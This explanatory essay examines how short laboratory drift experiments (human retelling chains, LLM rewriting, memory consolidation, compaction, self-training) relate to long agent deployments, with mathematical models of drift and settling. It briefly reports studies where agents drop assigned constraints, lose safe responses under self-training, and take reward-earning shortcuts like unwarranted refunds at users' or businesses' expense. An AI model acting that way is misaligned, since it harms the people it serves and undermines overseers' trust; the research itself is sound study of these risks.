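# What short laboratory drift experiments can show about long AI deployments

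## Drift chains and the three ways a value can change over time

Drift is change in something that passes through the same process many times. Psychologists have studied it since the 1930s in stories that people retell to one another. AI researchers now study it in language models that rewrite their own text and in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools to carry out tasks and that keep notes from one task to the next. Laboratory studies usually stop after five to a few hundred rounds, while an agent that works for months may rewrite its notes thousands of times.

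The basic tool is the chain, a sequence of steps in which each step takes the previous step's output as its input. A step is one pass through the process, such as a retelling, a memory rewrite or a round of retraining. For a deployed agent, a step is also an update. The state is whatever passes from one step to the next. Chain length is the number of steps in one chain, not the number of chains run in parallel.

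### From retold stories to rewritten text

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method, which he called serial reproduction, in his 1932 book *Remembering*. His earlier experiments had followed one person at a time. In the chapter on the new method, reprinted in *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), he explains that he now wanted to study the combined effect of changes made by many people. He thought a rumour or story passing through a group would eventually reach a "thoroughly conventionalised form", which would differ from group to group.

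The set-up has barely changed since. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) describes it as a chain in which one participant reads a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. The experimenter has every version and can see where a participant dropped or added a detail.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, review the findings from such chains. In many chains, the material changes in a particular direction. People pass on negative information more readily than positive, and social information more readily than other kinds. In other chains, the changes have no direction. In one experiment, participants resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous person's as exactly as they could. People cannot see size differences below about 3%, so everyone made a small error without knowing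 it. Theory predicted that the average size across many chains would stay the same while the sizes in different chains spread further apart. The spread did grow, by about as much as an imperceptible error of 3.43% per copy would produce.

The length of a chain can change what it appears to show. Derex and colleagues list a preference for stereotype-consistent details among the method's findings. But *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a study of a story about gender in which the first and second retellings favoured the details that went against the stereotype. A researcher who ended the chain there could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

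Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, replaced the people with language models. Each step follows one rule:

text₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = LLM(task, textᵢ)

At each step of a chain, a fresh instance of the model follows the same instruction, such as to rephrase the text or take inspiration from it. The model learns nothing along the way, so only the text carries over from one step to the next. The team started chains from 20 human-written texts and scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Scores late in a chain often differed significantly from scores after a single rewrite, so testing the model once would not have predicted them.

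A chain of this sort can be treated as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) treat chains of learners this way in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Two chains that reach the same text by different routes then have the same probabilities for every later step. This is easy to arrange for a text, but for an agent it holds only if the state includes everything the agent carries forward, which is a long list.

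### How a deployed agent changes

The behaviour of many agents changes over time even though their language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay frozen. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an always-on agent as one whose current behaviour depends on state left over from earlier sessions. In the paper, this state includes remembered facts and preferences, open commitments, permissions, login credentials and the rules for when to act unprompted.

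The effect can be large and beneficial. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights stored corrections and verdicts on their past work in an external memory. With Mistral Large as the model, their first-try success rate rose to 2.6 times that of an agent that looked things up in a fixed library.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, writes the update of such an agent as

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = M(xₜ, uₜ, eₜ, aₜ)

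Here xₜ is the agent's full state, uₜ the task it receives, eₜ the feedback from its surroundings, aₜ its action, and M everything that turns these into the next state. In the telephone game, only the text and a constant instruction go in, so the chain is closed. An agent's chain takes in new input from outside at every step, which may correct an error that a closed chain would have preserved or lead the agent to a state that a closed chain would never have reached.

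An agent's memory can change in several ways. In reflection, the agent reviews what it did and stores a lesson for later use. Consolidation rewrites stored experience into shorter lessons or summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a user who likes mild spicy food. One rewrite turns this into "likes spicy food", a later one into "loves very spicy food", and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. The example is invented, but memory consolidation is already sold commercially. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled job that reviews an agent's past sessions and restructures its memory. Developers can approve each change or let the job update memory automatically.

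Compaction summarises or deletes earlier context to keep an agent within its token limit, the amount of text the model can read at once. Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a developers' guide from Anthropic, explains that a compaction summary covers the entire conversation, including any earlier summaries. Repeated compaction is therefore a chain in the strict sense, much like Bartlett's. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that, of 20 project constraints put through repeated compaction, 91% survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third, averaged over five runs. The uncompacted conversation preserved all of them. Every constraint deliberately departed from common practice (Python 3.11 where 3.12 would be usual, a limit of 73 milliseconds where most would pick 100), and the losses were in the direction of the usual choice, so the change was directed, unlike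 the change in the handaxes.

Retraining changes a model more deeply because it alters the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained models for 200 steps on solving coding problems that the models wrote themselves, and checked every ten steps how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. The rate trended downwards throughout, though nobody had added harmful material to the training.

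These routes also feed into one another. Tallam rewrote an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let it build up memories while users rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description. The agent's score on a judge's scale for decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0, then fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The experiment was small, with one family of models and five test tasks, and it didn't test an agent that met the same users under the careful description. Some of what persisted may therefore come from the users rather than the edit. Either way, the shift persisted in the agent's memory, and anyone reading only the restored description would have missed it.

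### What a study of value drift tracks

Most tests of agents measure task accuracy, such as whether the code ran or the answer was right, against a fixed standard outside the agent. A study of value drift instead compares the agent's behavior with its own earlier behavior or with the instructions it started under.

Stated values are the simplest to measure, because the experimenter can ask the same question before and after and record whether the answer changed. Choices are actions that imply a stance, such as which tool the agent picks. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, as conversations lengthened and weights stayed frozen. After debates with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices, while Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its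 choices. When another model tried to persuade them over two to ten rounds, stated positions moved early and then stabilised, but choices kept shifting as the conversations got longer. An experimenter who only asked questions would have missed that later change.

Choices can also shift without any argument. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as cost-consciousness in an agent's memory, then gave the agent tasks where those preferences did not apply. Across eight models, the agents' tool settings got worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

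The third common measure is goal adherence, which is whether the agent still pursues its assigned goal within the limits it was given. The compaction experiment above in effect measured this by counting the constraints that survived. High test scores are poor evidence of goal adherence. Most of the models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did extremely well on single-turn benchmarks, but many of them still drifted under pressure from their context.

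Accuracy and values can even move in opposite directions. Shao and colleagues gave leading models a record of past cases in which a shortcut, such as a customer-service agent handing out refunds, had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action with the best track record at the expense of the user or the business. The researchers wrote those records by hand, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real deployments. But on a dashboard that showed only customer ratings, the refunds would have looked like progress.

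### Three kinds of change

Suppose a study reduces the state to one number, xₜ, the agent's score at step t on some value. For example, the score could measure, from 0 to 100, how strongly the agent agrees that a customer should hear about a product's faults. That number can change in three simple ways. In the formulas, εₜ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², drawn anew at each step.

**Random-walk drift** consists of undirected changes that add up, with nothing pulling the state back:

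x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = xₜ + εₜ

The variances of independent errors add, so after t steps the variance is tσ² and the typical distance from the start is σ√t. If the typical error is half a point per step, the score has usually moved about 2 points after 20 steps, and its curve is a ragged line close to the starting value. After 10,000 steps the typical distance is 50 points, half the scale, unless the ends of the scale limit it first. The score can move far from its start, and no level pulls it back. The average over many chains stays flat, like the average handaxe, so an average alone can completely hide this kind of drift.

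**Saturating convergence** is change that slows and levels off near a resting point μ set by the system:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = μ + φ(xₜ − μ) + εₜ

The carry-over coefficient φ is the fraction of a deviation that survives one step. If φ is 0.8, an agent that starts 30 points from its resting point is on average 24 points away after one step, about 3 after ten and a third of a point after twenty. It moves quickly at first, then levels off and fluctuates slightly around the resting point, where it remains at step 10,000. If φ is 1, μ drops out and the chain becomes the random walk. If φ is just below 1, the pull towards the resting point is so weak that it is barely detectable in 20 steps. An attractor is a resting point towards which chains move from many different starts.

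**An abrupt shift** is a large change within one or a few steps, after a stretch with little change. Its hazard h is the probability that the shift happens at a given step, if none has happened yet. When h is constant,

P(no shift in t steps) = (1 − h)ᵗ

Each chain's value stays flat, jumps once and then stays flat again. With a hazard of one in a thousand per step, 98% of chains don't jump within 20 steps, but fewer than one in 20,000 gets through 10,000 steps without jumping. Averaging can mislead here too. If all the jumps are the same size but happen at different times, the average over many chains rises smoothly and levels off, exactly as it would under convergence with φ = 1 − h, so the two can be distinguished only by looking at individual chains.

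Real agents can mix these patterns, for example by settling at one resting point and later jumping to another. Still, it matters a great deal which one dominates. If an agent converges, developers can let it settle, examine it, and expect much the same agent months later. The resting point may be bad, but they can find that out early. If the agent follows a random walk, any clean test result becomes less reliable over time, and the remedy is to reset the agent's state at intervals. Lam and colleagues propose doing this by periodically checking memory against an unaltered log. They prove that this limits drift to what can build up between two checks, provided each check leaves only a bounded error. Without checks, their bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. That bound describes the worst case, in which every error points the same way. Errors in a random walk partly cancel, so the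 drift typically grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Neither an early examination nor infrequent resets help much against abrupt shifts, since the agent may behave perfectly until the shift occurs.

Tallam expects the main danger for agents that modify themselves to be the accumulation of locally reasonable updates, rather than abrupt misalignment. That may be right, but the experiment in *Layered Mutability* only compares an agent before and after, without measuring the changes in between. The compaction figures do track successive changes, but only for three steps. They are about as consistent with a decline towards zero as with a levelling-off at some core of constraints that every summary retains, and the difference would matter greatly for an agent on its hundredth compaction. So how much can we learn from a chain of 20 or 200 steps about an agent that will take 10,000,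 and can we use such a chain to distinguish between a random walk, convergence and a rare abrupt shift?

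## How many steps laboratory studies run and how many a deployed agent takes

Chains of human retellers are the shortest. Acerbi notes that three retellings are standard, and that researchers consider them enough to show which details people prefer to pass on. The 2022 experiment put 1,080 people into 360 chains of three, and each chain passed on a story of five or six sentences. In half the chains, one detail was negative, disgusting or threatening (contaminated faeces as the likely source of a hospital outbreak, for instance). The other half had a neutral detail in its place. Researchers can learn which details people prefer by comparing the two halves, so it hardly matters how the story would have changed over another fifty retellings. In a single chain of 1,080 people, one careless reteller could have decided the result.

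Language models made longer chains easier to run. In 2023, Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave GPT-3.5 the retelling task and scored how much of the original story's information survived, which measures losses but not additions. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted additions, and had 1,068 people rate the retellings for emotion. The emotions stayed stable, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield had found an increase in negative information. The choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the length of the chain.

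In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), pairs of Llama 3 agents learned made-up words for 27 combinations of shape, colour and number, then used them in a guessing game. A new pair then learned part of the resulting vocabulary. The researchers ran six such chains, each eight generations long. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps, with 100 chains for every combination of six models and three instructions, or 90,000 rewrites in all.

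In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English documents into another language and back 100 times. Their main experiment used 450 documents, six languages and two models, which comes to 5,400 chains. By the tenth round of one chain through Thai, a text about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs had become one about a bus with a $50,000 fine.

The studies closest to a working agent carry memory over from one session to the next. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, which gives an agent a series of simulated sessions of roughly 1,700 to 2,000 words each. After every session, the agent's memory system uses the conversation to update its memory. At checkpoints, the agent answers test questions without changing the memory, so these tests don't count as steps. The team completed more than 400 runs of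 50 to 200 sessions each, and its current material is enough for runs of about 240 sessions.

| Process and study | Chain length | Number of chains | What carries over | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human retelling (Acerbi) | 3 people | 360 | A short story | Effect of one emotive detail |
| Repeated compaction (*Facts as First Class Objects*) | 3 rounds | 5 runs | A conversation summary | Surviving project constraints |
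| Artificial languages (Kouwenhoven and colleagues) | 8 generations | 6 | Part of a vocabulary | Ease of learning, structure, success in communication |
| Two copies of a model in free conversation | 30 turns | Several per model | The growing transcript | Recurring topics and repetition |
| Rewriting (Perez and colleagues) | 50 rewrites | 100 per model and instruction | The whole text | Toxicity, positivity, difficulty, length |
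| Translation and back (Mohamed and colleagues) | 100 round trips | 450 per model and language | The whole text | Factual accuracy, similarity to the original |
| Self-training (Shao and colleagues) | 200 training steps | Several models | Model weights | Safe responses to harmful requests |
| Memory upkeep (Zhu and colleagues) | 50 to 200 sessions | Over 400 runs | The memory store | Accuracy on fixed questions |

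The lengths in this table are in different units. Each generation in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study has four rounds of 30 interactions, and each interaction updates the word for one of the 15 items in play. A chain of eight generations therefore has 960 interactions. Mohamed and colleagues' 100 round trips contain 200 translations, and some of their other experiments route a single round trip through several languages.

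The meaning of "round" varies even more in research on training. Each of Shao and colleagues' 200 steps is a small adjustment to one model's weights. In studies of model collapse, where each new model learns from text the previous model wrote, a round is an entire training run.

A session doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of deployment time either. AgingBench's 200 sessions cover most of a working year if each one stands for a working day, but only about four days if each stands for a half-hourly wake-up.

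### Wake-ups, writes and compactions in a year

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, wakes itself at regular intervals to look for anything that needs attention. OpenClaw documents a default interval of 30 minutes, which gives

2 × 24 × 365 = 17,520 wake-ups a year

17,520 / 50 ≈ 350

so a year of wake-ups is about 350 times as long as one of Perez and colleagues' chains. The figure depends heavily on one setting. OpenClaw's default becomes an hour for users who sign in through Anthropic, and its documentation includes an example that limits wake-ups to the hours between 9am and 10pm. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the documentation of a similar feature in the Hermes agent, leaves the interval to the user, with a minimum of 60 seconds.

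| Process | Interval | Steps a year, at most | Multiple of a 50-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes wake-ups, shortest setting | 1 minute | 525,600 | 10,512 |
| OpenClaw wake-ups, default | 30 minutes | 17,520 | 350 |
| OpenClaw wake-ups, 9am to 10pm only | 30 minutes | 9,490 | 190 |
| OpenClaw wake-ups, Anthropic sign-in | 1 hour | 8,760 | 175 |
| OpenClaw memory consolidation | 1 day | 365 | 7 |

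These figures are all upper limits. Hermes wakes only when it is idle. OpenClaw skips a wake-up when the agent is busy, when its checklist is empty or when no listed task is due. If the agent finds nothing to do, it replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw normally discards. Users can also set every wake-up to start in a fresh session without the earlier conversation, which cuts the input from around 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. Unless the agent changes a file, such a wake-up passes nothing on to the next one, so a year of them is 17,520 separate chains of one step each.

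Memory changes much less often. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a consolidation job that runs at 3 a.m. every night by default, or 365 times a year. That is less than twice the length of the longest AgingBench runs, so these runs are already close to a year of deployment when measured by consolidations. An agent on OpenClaw's example schedule of every six hours, however, would reach 1,460 consolidations a year.

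Compactions depend on how much the agent reads and writes. Their number is roughly

compactions ≈ new tokens / (context window − summary length)

Suppose an agent takes in a million new tokens a day and compacts its context to a 10,000-token summary whenever it fills its 200,000-token window. It compacts about five times a day, or about 1,900 times a year. These compactions form a single chain only if the same session continues all year. OpenClaw allows sessions to expire daily, and an agent that starts afresh every morning goes through 365 chains of about five compactions each, connected only by what it saved to memory.

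Some agents keep one job going for much longer. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes runs of hours or days in which a program may call the model thousands of times. He warns that the original goal loses fidelity as the agent summarises it and then summarises the summary. He also reports that Anthropic found compaction insufficient for very long jobs and had the surrounding software close the session and rebuild it from a structured handoff file. Each reset is a step with a severe bottleneck, because the next session inherits only that file from the last one's context.

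Token totals are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending-machine business and up to 2,000 messages to run it, with five runs per model. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. But the model receives up to 30,000 tokens of recent history again at each turn, and about 830 turns with a full window would use 25 million tokens. Most of the total is therefore probably repeated history.

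Counts of memory writes can mislead too, because a write becomes a step in a chain only when a later step reads it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of its business into a scratchpad every simulated day but never retrieved any of these summaries. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing may have helped the model reason, as thinking aloud would. But once a summary dropped out of the 30,000-token window, it no longer influenced anything the agent did.

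Even so, Vending-Bench is long by the standards of agent tests. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) showed a chart that puts other benchmarks at 10 to 175 turns and the successor, Vending-Bench 2, at about 2,000 (reproduced by the conference organiser, AI Engineer, 2026). He cautioned that Claude had generated the chart and that he had not surveyed every benchmark. Each Vending-Bench 2 run covers a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. OpenClaw's default schedule has about nine times as many wake-ups in a year as the chart gives turns for that run.

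### Converting writes into full replacements

The factor of 350 would mean something if a wake-up did to an agent what a rewrite does to a text. In the telephone game each step replaces the whole text, so every sentence has 50 chances to change. Most memory operations touch far less. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, distinguish storing a record of what happened, reflecting on one record, and abstracting rules from many. Storage and reflection only add a new entry m′ to the memory M:

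M ← M ∪ {m′}

Everything already there stays unchanged. Abstraction is a form of consolidation, and if the agent then discards the original records, a large part of its state changes in one step.

A rough conversion puts these on a common scale. If a memory holds N entries and each write changes k of them, then after n writes the average entry has gone through

R = nk / N

rewrites, and the memory as a whole has undergone the equivalent of R full replacements.

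Take the agent with 17,520 wake-ups a year. Suppose that one wake-up in ten leads to a write, and that each write changes one entry in a memory of 1,000:

n = 17,520 / 10 = 1,752

R = 1,752 × 1 / 1,000 ≈ 1.75

By this measure, the laboratory chain is the longer one, with 50 full replacements, about 29 times as many as the agent's memory undergoes in a year. If the agent's 1,752 writes fall at random on its 1,000 entries, about 17% of the entries remain unchanged all year, since (1 − 1/1,000)^1,752 ≈ 0.17.

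In practice, an agent rewrites some memory entries more often than others. Suppose half of the writes go to ten entries that the agent uses constantly, such as its description of the user and its current priorities. Each of those ten is then rewritten about 88 times in the year, while the other 990 average less than one rewrite each. A 50-step experiment is too short to represent the ten but more than long enough for the rest. Suppose the agent also keeps a one-page plan, which it rewrites in full at the beginning and end of every wake-up. The plan is then replaced 35,040 times, 700 times as often as the laboratory text. All these inputs are invented, but they show that the wake-up schedule alone is a poor guide to how much a text changes, since the same agent's memory can change far less than a laboratory text while its plan changes far more.

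For a random walk, the conversion has a mathematical basis. Let the agent's score be the average over its N entries, and let each rewrite of an entry add an independent error with variance σ². A write to one entry moves the average by only 1/N of that error, which adds σ²/N² to the variance. A full replacement adds N such errors at once:

N × σ²/N² = σ²/N

So N single-entry writes produce as much random-walk drift as one full replacement. This doesn't hold if the full replacement pushes every entry the same way, for example when a model makes the entire file a little more cheerful. The errors then don't cancel, and the replacement adds a variance of σ², N times as much, so a thousand small writes may be much safer than one full replacement.

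For abrupt shifts, dividing by N can be badly wrong. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently fix a tool's settings, and that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. One write to such an entry can change what the agent does, whatever the other 999 entries contain. If every write carries the same small risk of such a change, the total risk depends on the 1,752 writes rather than the 1.75 replacements. The right count depends on which kind of change an experimenter is looking for.

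The conversion also depends on which memory entries the agent uses. Luo and colleagues separate the whole memory from the part that the agent retrieves for a task. Even a badly drifted entry affects behaviour only in tasks where the agent retrieves it. A better conversion would therefore weight each rewrite by how often the agent retrieves that entry, which a developer could take from the retrieval log.

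OpenClaw's nightly consolidation is a real case with published limits. By default, OpenClaw rejects a rewrite that removes more than 25% of the earlier entries. If every night reached that limit, and each removed entry made way for a new one, the memory would go through

365 × 0.25 ≈ 91

full replacements a year, somewhat more than the 50 in Perez and colleagues' chains. If 1% changed each night, the year would amount to fewer than four. The limit also applies to each night separately. Ten nights in a row at 25% would leave only about 6% of the original entries (0.75¹⁰), assuming that old and new entries are equally likely to go.

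Even 91 replacements would differ from 91 retellings, because the model in OpenClaw's consolidation only decides which entries to add, merge or supersede. Ordinary software then assembles the file from the agent's dated notes, and entries outside those decisions stay identical, byte for byte. OpenClaw also removes recalled memories from the transcripts used in consolidation, so that the agent can't relearn them as new information. The wording of a memory therefore isn't repeatedly paraphrased, but the selection of memories can still drift because each night's choices start from the file left by previous nights.

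Retraining fits the conversion worst. A single training step typically adjusts nearly all of a model's weights, which would count as a full replacement, but the changes are so small that the model behaves almost as before. By that count, Shao and colleagues' run is four times as long as a 50-step text chain, though one careless rewrite can change a text more than dozens of training steps change a model. For retraining, it makes more sense to measure how much behaviour changes between checks, for instance in the rate of safe responses, than to count how many weights changed.

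### Changes that follow the calendar

Some changes during a deployment have nothing to do with how many steps the agent has taken. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put an AI agent in charge of a real café in Stockholm. Petersson recounts that the café lost money for a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, which once agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount, and that the team then replaced the model with GPT-5.5. The new model had the café's operating history but operated in a different market, because newspaper coverage of the launch had brought in unusual demand at the beginning. The profit chart therefore can't isolate the effect of replacing the model.

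Rates per step mean little for such events. If a developer replaces an agent's model three times a year, and each waking counts as one step, an agent that wakes every half hour has one replacement in 5,840 steps. An agent that wakes once a day has one in about 122. The rate per step differs by a factor of 48, although both agents have the same three replacements on the same dates. An experimenter who measured the rate on the slower agent and applied it to the faster one would predict 144 replacements a year.

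Software updates can change how an agent's state changes. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes nightly consolidation as optional and off by default, but it now runs unless the user turns it off. An update could take a user who never touched the setting from no consolidations a year to 365. An experiment on the older version would have studied a different process, no matter how many steps it ran.

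The world also changes while an agent is idle. Ding and colleagues note that stale memories can override fresh observations because nothing marks them as expired. An agent left idle for three months takes no steps and its memory stays the same, but its behaviour may be wrong when it resumes, because that memory may contain an old address, an outdated price list and a permission that its user thought had ended.

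Zhu and colleagues build this distinction into their benchmark. They separate decline that builds up, as an agent compresses its history and similar memories crowd each other out, from decline that follows an event, such as a changed fact or a new model. To study a model replacement, they swap the model at a chosen session and compare the run with a paired run that keeps the old one. Both runs have taken the same number of steps, so the difference between them comes from the swap, apart from chance variation. The comparison measures the effect of a replacement but not how often replacements happen, which depends on the developer's plans.

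In the records of a single deployed agent, the two influences are much harder to separate. As a first approximation, the change in some score after n steps and T months is

change ≈ a·n + b·T

where a is the average effect of a step and b that of a month. On a fixed schedule n and T rise in exact proportion, so one agent's record cannot tell a large a from a large b. Agents on different schedules over the same months could.

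In Vending-Bench, the number of steps per simulated day varies widely, because each action advances the clock by anything from five minutes to five hours and an agent can also skip to the next day. The longest run, by o3-mini, lasted 222 simulated days, at no more than nine messages a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run had 1,076 messages over about 18 days, or 60 a day. When plotted by day, average tool use by both models declines over time. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline to the shrinking number of runs still going on later days, though o3-mini also had long stretches of near inactivity.

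Most Vending-Bench runs took between five and ten hours of real time. At that speed, a laboratory could run a year's worth of wake-ups, 17,520 of one message each, in two to four days. The run would not include events that can happen during a year of deployment, such as a model replacement, a software update or the user moving house, unless the experimenter added them.

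## What makes a chain settle and how fast

The best argument for trusting short experiments is that many chains stop changing early. If a chain settles within 20 steps, it hardly matters that a deployed agent will take 10,000. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang) recounts one of Bartlett's chains, in which people redrew a picture of an owl from memory. After 20 drawings the owl had become a cat. *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information* (Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which each person learned how one quantity depends on another from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the first person had learned, the chains ended in a straight line, which sloped upward in 28 of 32 cases.

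### Learners drift towards what they already expect

Griffiths and Kalish offer an explanation of why such chains settle. They study iterated learning, in which each learner forms a hypothesis from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Before seeing any examples, a learner gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h), called the prior. After seeing examples d, it updates this to the posterior:

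P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 70% has a 70% chance.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that a chain of such learners converges to their shared prior. After enough steps, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h is simply P(h), whatever the first learner saw. The core of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The examples d then occur with probability P(d), exactly as the next learner expects, so the chance that the next learner picks h, summed over all possible examples, is

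Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

A distribution that matches the prior therefore stays the same. Any other distribution moves towards the prior, because the first examples enter the chain only once while the prior enters at every step. If language models behave similarly, the end of a chain depends on the tendencies the model learned in training and hardly at all on the starting text.

The proof describes the average over many chains, and a single chain never has to stop moving. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages. Let u be the probability that a learner switches from language 2 to language 1, and v the probability of the opposite switch. The share of chains in language 1 settles at u/(u + v), and the carry-over coefficient is

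φ = 1 − u − v

With u = 0.06 and v = 0.04, the share settles at 60% and any deviation from it halves in about seven steps, though individual chains keep switching. If both probabilities are a hundred times smaller, the share still settles at 60%, but the half-life is about 690 steps. Each chain then typically stays in the same language for around 2,000 steps before changing all at once. The same process can therefore look like an abrupt shift in a single chain even though the share across many chains converges.

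Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, simulated chains with 260 possible languages. When each learner saw ten examples, some languages lasted for hundreds of steps. Over 10,000 steps, the share of time the chain spent in each language still matched the prior. A 50-step experiment on the same learners could easily have shown only one language.

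If u and v are both zero, every learner copies the previous learner's language perfectly, so the first learner's language lasts forever. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state that a chain can enter but never leave. When a system has several sinks, the starting point influences which one a chain ends up in.

The result also changes if learners always pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one according to its posterior probability. Suppose that half of all examples fit both languages, 5% of utterances contain an error, and learners start with a 60% prior for language 1. Learners who sample end up with language 1 in 60% of cases. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, learners who always pick the most probable language end up with it in about 95% of cases. The figure would be the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, so even a mild preference can be strongly amplified,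 and an experimenter can't infer the strength of the preference from the result.

Language models can run close to either extreme, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable next word. An experiment run at one temperature may therefore give the wrong resting point for an agent deployed at another, even if the chain in the experiment settles completely.

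### The more a step passes on, the slower the chain settles

The speed depends on the bottleneck, the limited amount of information that passes from one step to the next. It is easiest to calculate for a learner who estimates a proportion, such as how often customers want to hear about a product's faults. The learner's prior is worth a + b imaginary observations, a of them "yes" and b of them "no". It receives n observations from the previous learner, in which the expected share of "yes" is pₜ. Its estimate pools the two sets, and it passes on n new observations at the estimated rate. On average,

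p₍ₜ₊₁₎ = (n pₜ + a) / (n + a + b)

The value that stays the same under this rule is μ = a/(a + b), the prior's own proportion. Subtracting it from both sides gives

p₍ₜ₊₁₎ − μ = [n / (n + a + b)] × (pₜ − μ)

so the carry-over coefficient is

φ = n / (n + a + b)

and the half-life, the number of steps in which a deviation halves, is ln 2 / ln(1/φ). Griffiths and colleagues derive the same form for a learner who estimates the average of a bell-shaped distribution. For a prior worth ten observations, the formula gives:

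| Observations passed on | Carry-over coefficient | Half-life in steps | Deviation left after 50 steps | Deviation left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 100 | 0.909 | 7 | 0.9% | Practically none |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 70 | 61% | Practically none |
| 100,000 | 0.9999 | 6,900 | 99.5% | 37% |

All four chains have the same resting point, but a 50-step experiment would reveal it only in the first two. Suppose the resting point is 0.5 and the last chain starts at 0.8. In 50 steps, the pull moves the chain by 0.0015 on average, while chance typically moves it by about 0.009, so nobody could tell from the data that it is converging.

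Laboratory chains usually have narrow bottlenecks, such as one short story, one paragraph or part of a vocabulary. A deployed agent may keep most of its memory from one step to the next, like the chains in the bottom row of the table. If so, the fast settling in the laboratory would be a result of the experiments' design. The same agent can have both narrow and wide bottlenecks. Compaction is narrow, so anything that exists only in the conversation should move quickly towards the model's usual choices. In the compaction experiment described earlier, more than half of the unusual project constraints were gone after three rounds, which is consistent with this. An archive of 100,000 notes that the agent rarely rewrites could take years to move as far.

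An agent also learns from the world. Suppose that at each step it adds w fresh observations, with a share q of "yes", and still passes on only n. The carry-over coefficient becomes

φ = n / (n + w + a + b)

and the resting point becomes (wq + a)/(w + a + b). With n = 100,000 and w = 1,000, the half-life falls from 6,900 steps to about 70, and the resting point depends almost entirely on q. So the slow settling in the table applies only to agents that learn little from outside. But a closed laboratory chain of the same model would settle at 0.5, the model's prior, while the deployed agent would settle near whatever its customers told it.

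#### A test with people

Griffiths and colleagues tested the effect of the bottleneck with human learners. On each trial, participants saw a horizontal bar and guessed the matching height on a vertical slider. The first person in each chain learned a falling line, in which longer bars went with lower heights. Each later person learned from the previous person's answers. Each of the three conditions had five chains. Depending on the condition, learners saw four examples once, the same four examples ten times each, or 40 different examples. A chain stopped when someone's answers followed a rising line, or after 11 people.

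With four examples, all five chains switched to a rising line, after one, three, five, six and ten people. With 40 presentations, either of four examples repeated or of 40 different ones, only two of the five chains in each condition switched, and the other three still had the falling line at the eleventh person. This agrees with the formula's prediction that chains settle more slowly when each person passes on more, though 15 chains are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Repeating four examples slowed the change about as much as showing 40 different ones, so an agent's memory may change more slowly partly because it has several copies of the same note.

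The experiment also shows that averaging over chains can make a sudden change look gradual. The slope of the line rose gradually when averaged over the five chains in a condition, but within a single chain it usually flipped from falling to rising in a few steps. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people have several separate expectations about such lines, rather than one preference that steadily changes the slope. Because the researchers ended each chain at its first rising line, the experiment doesn't show whether later participants would have kept the line rising.

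#### States with many parts

A memory contains many separate settings, and a chain settles only once each has lost its original value. Rafferty (2009), in *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, finds that chains of learners need on the order of n log n steps to converge when learning n yes-or-no settings or a ranking of n constraints.

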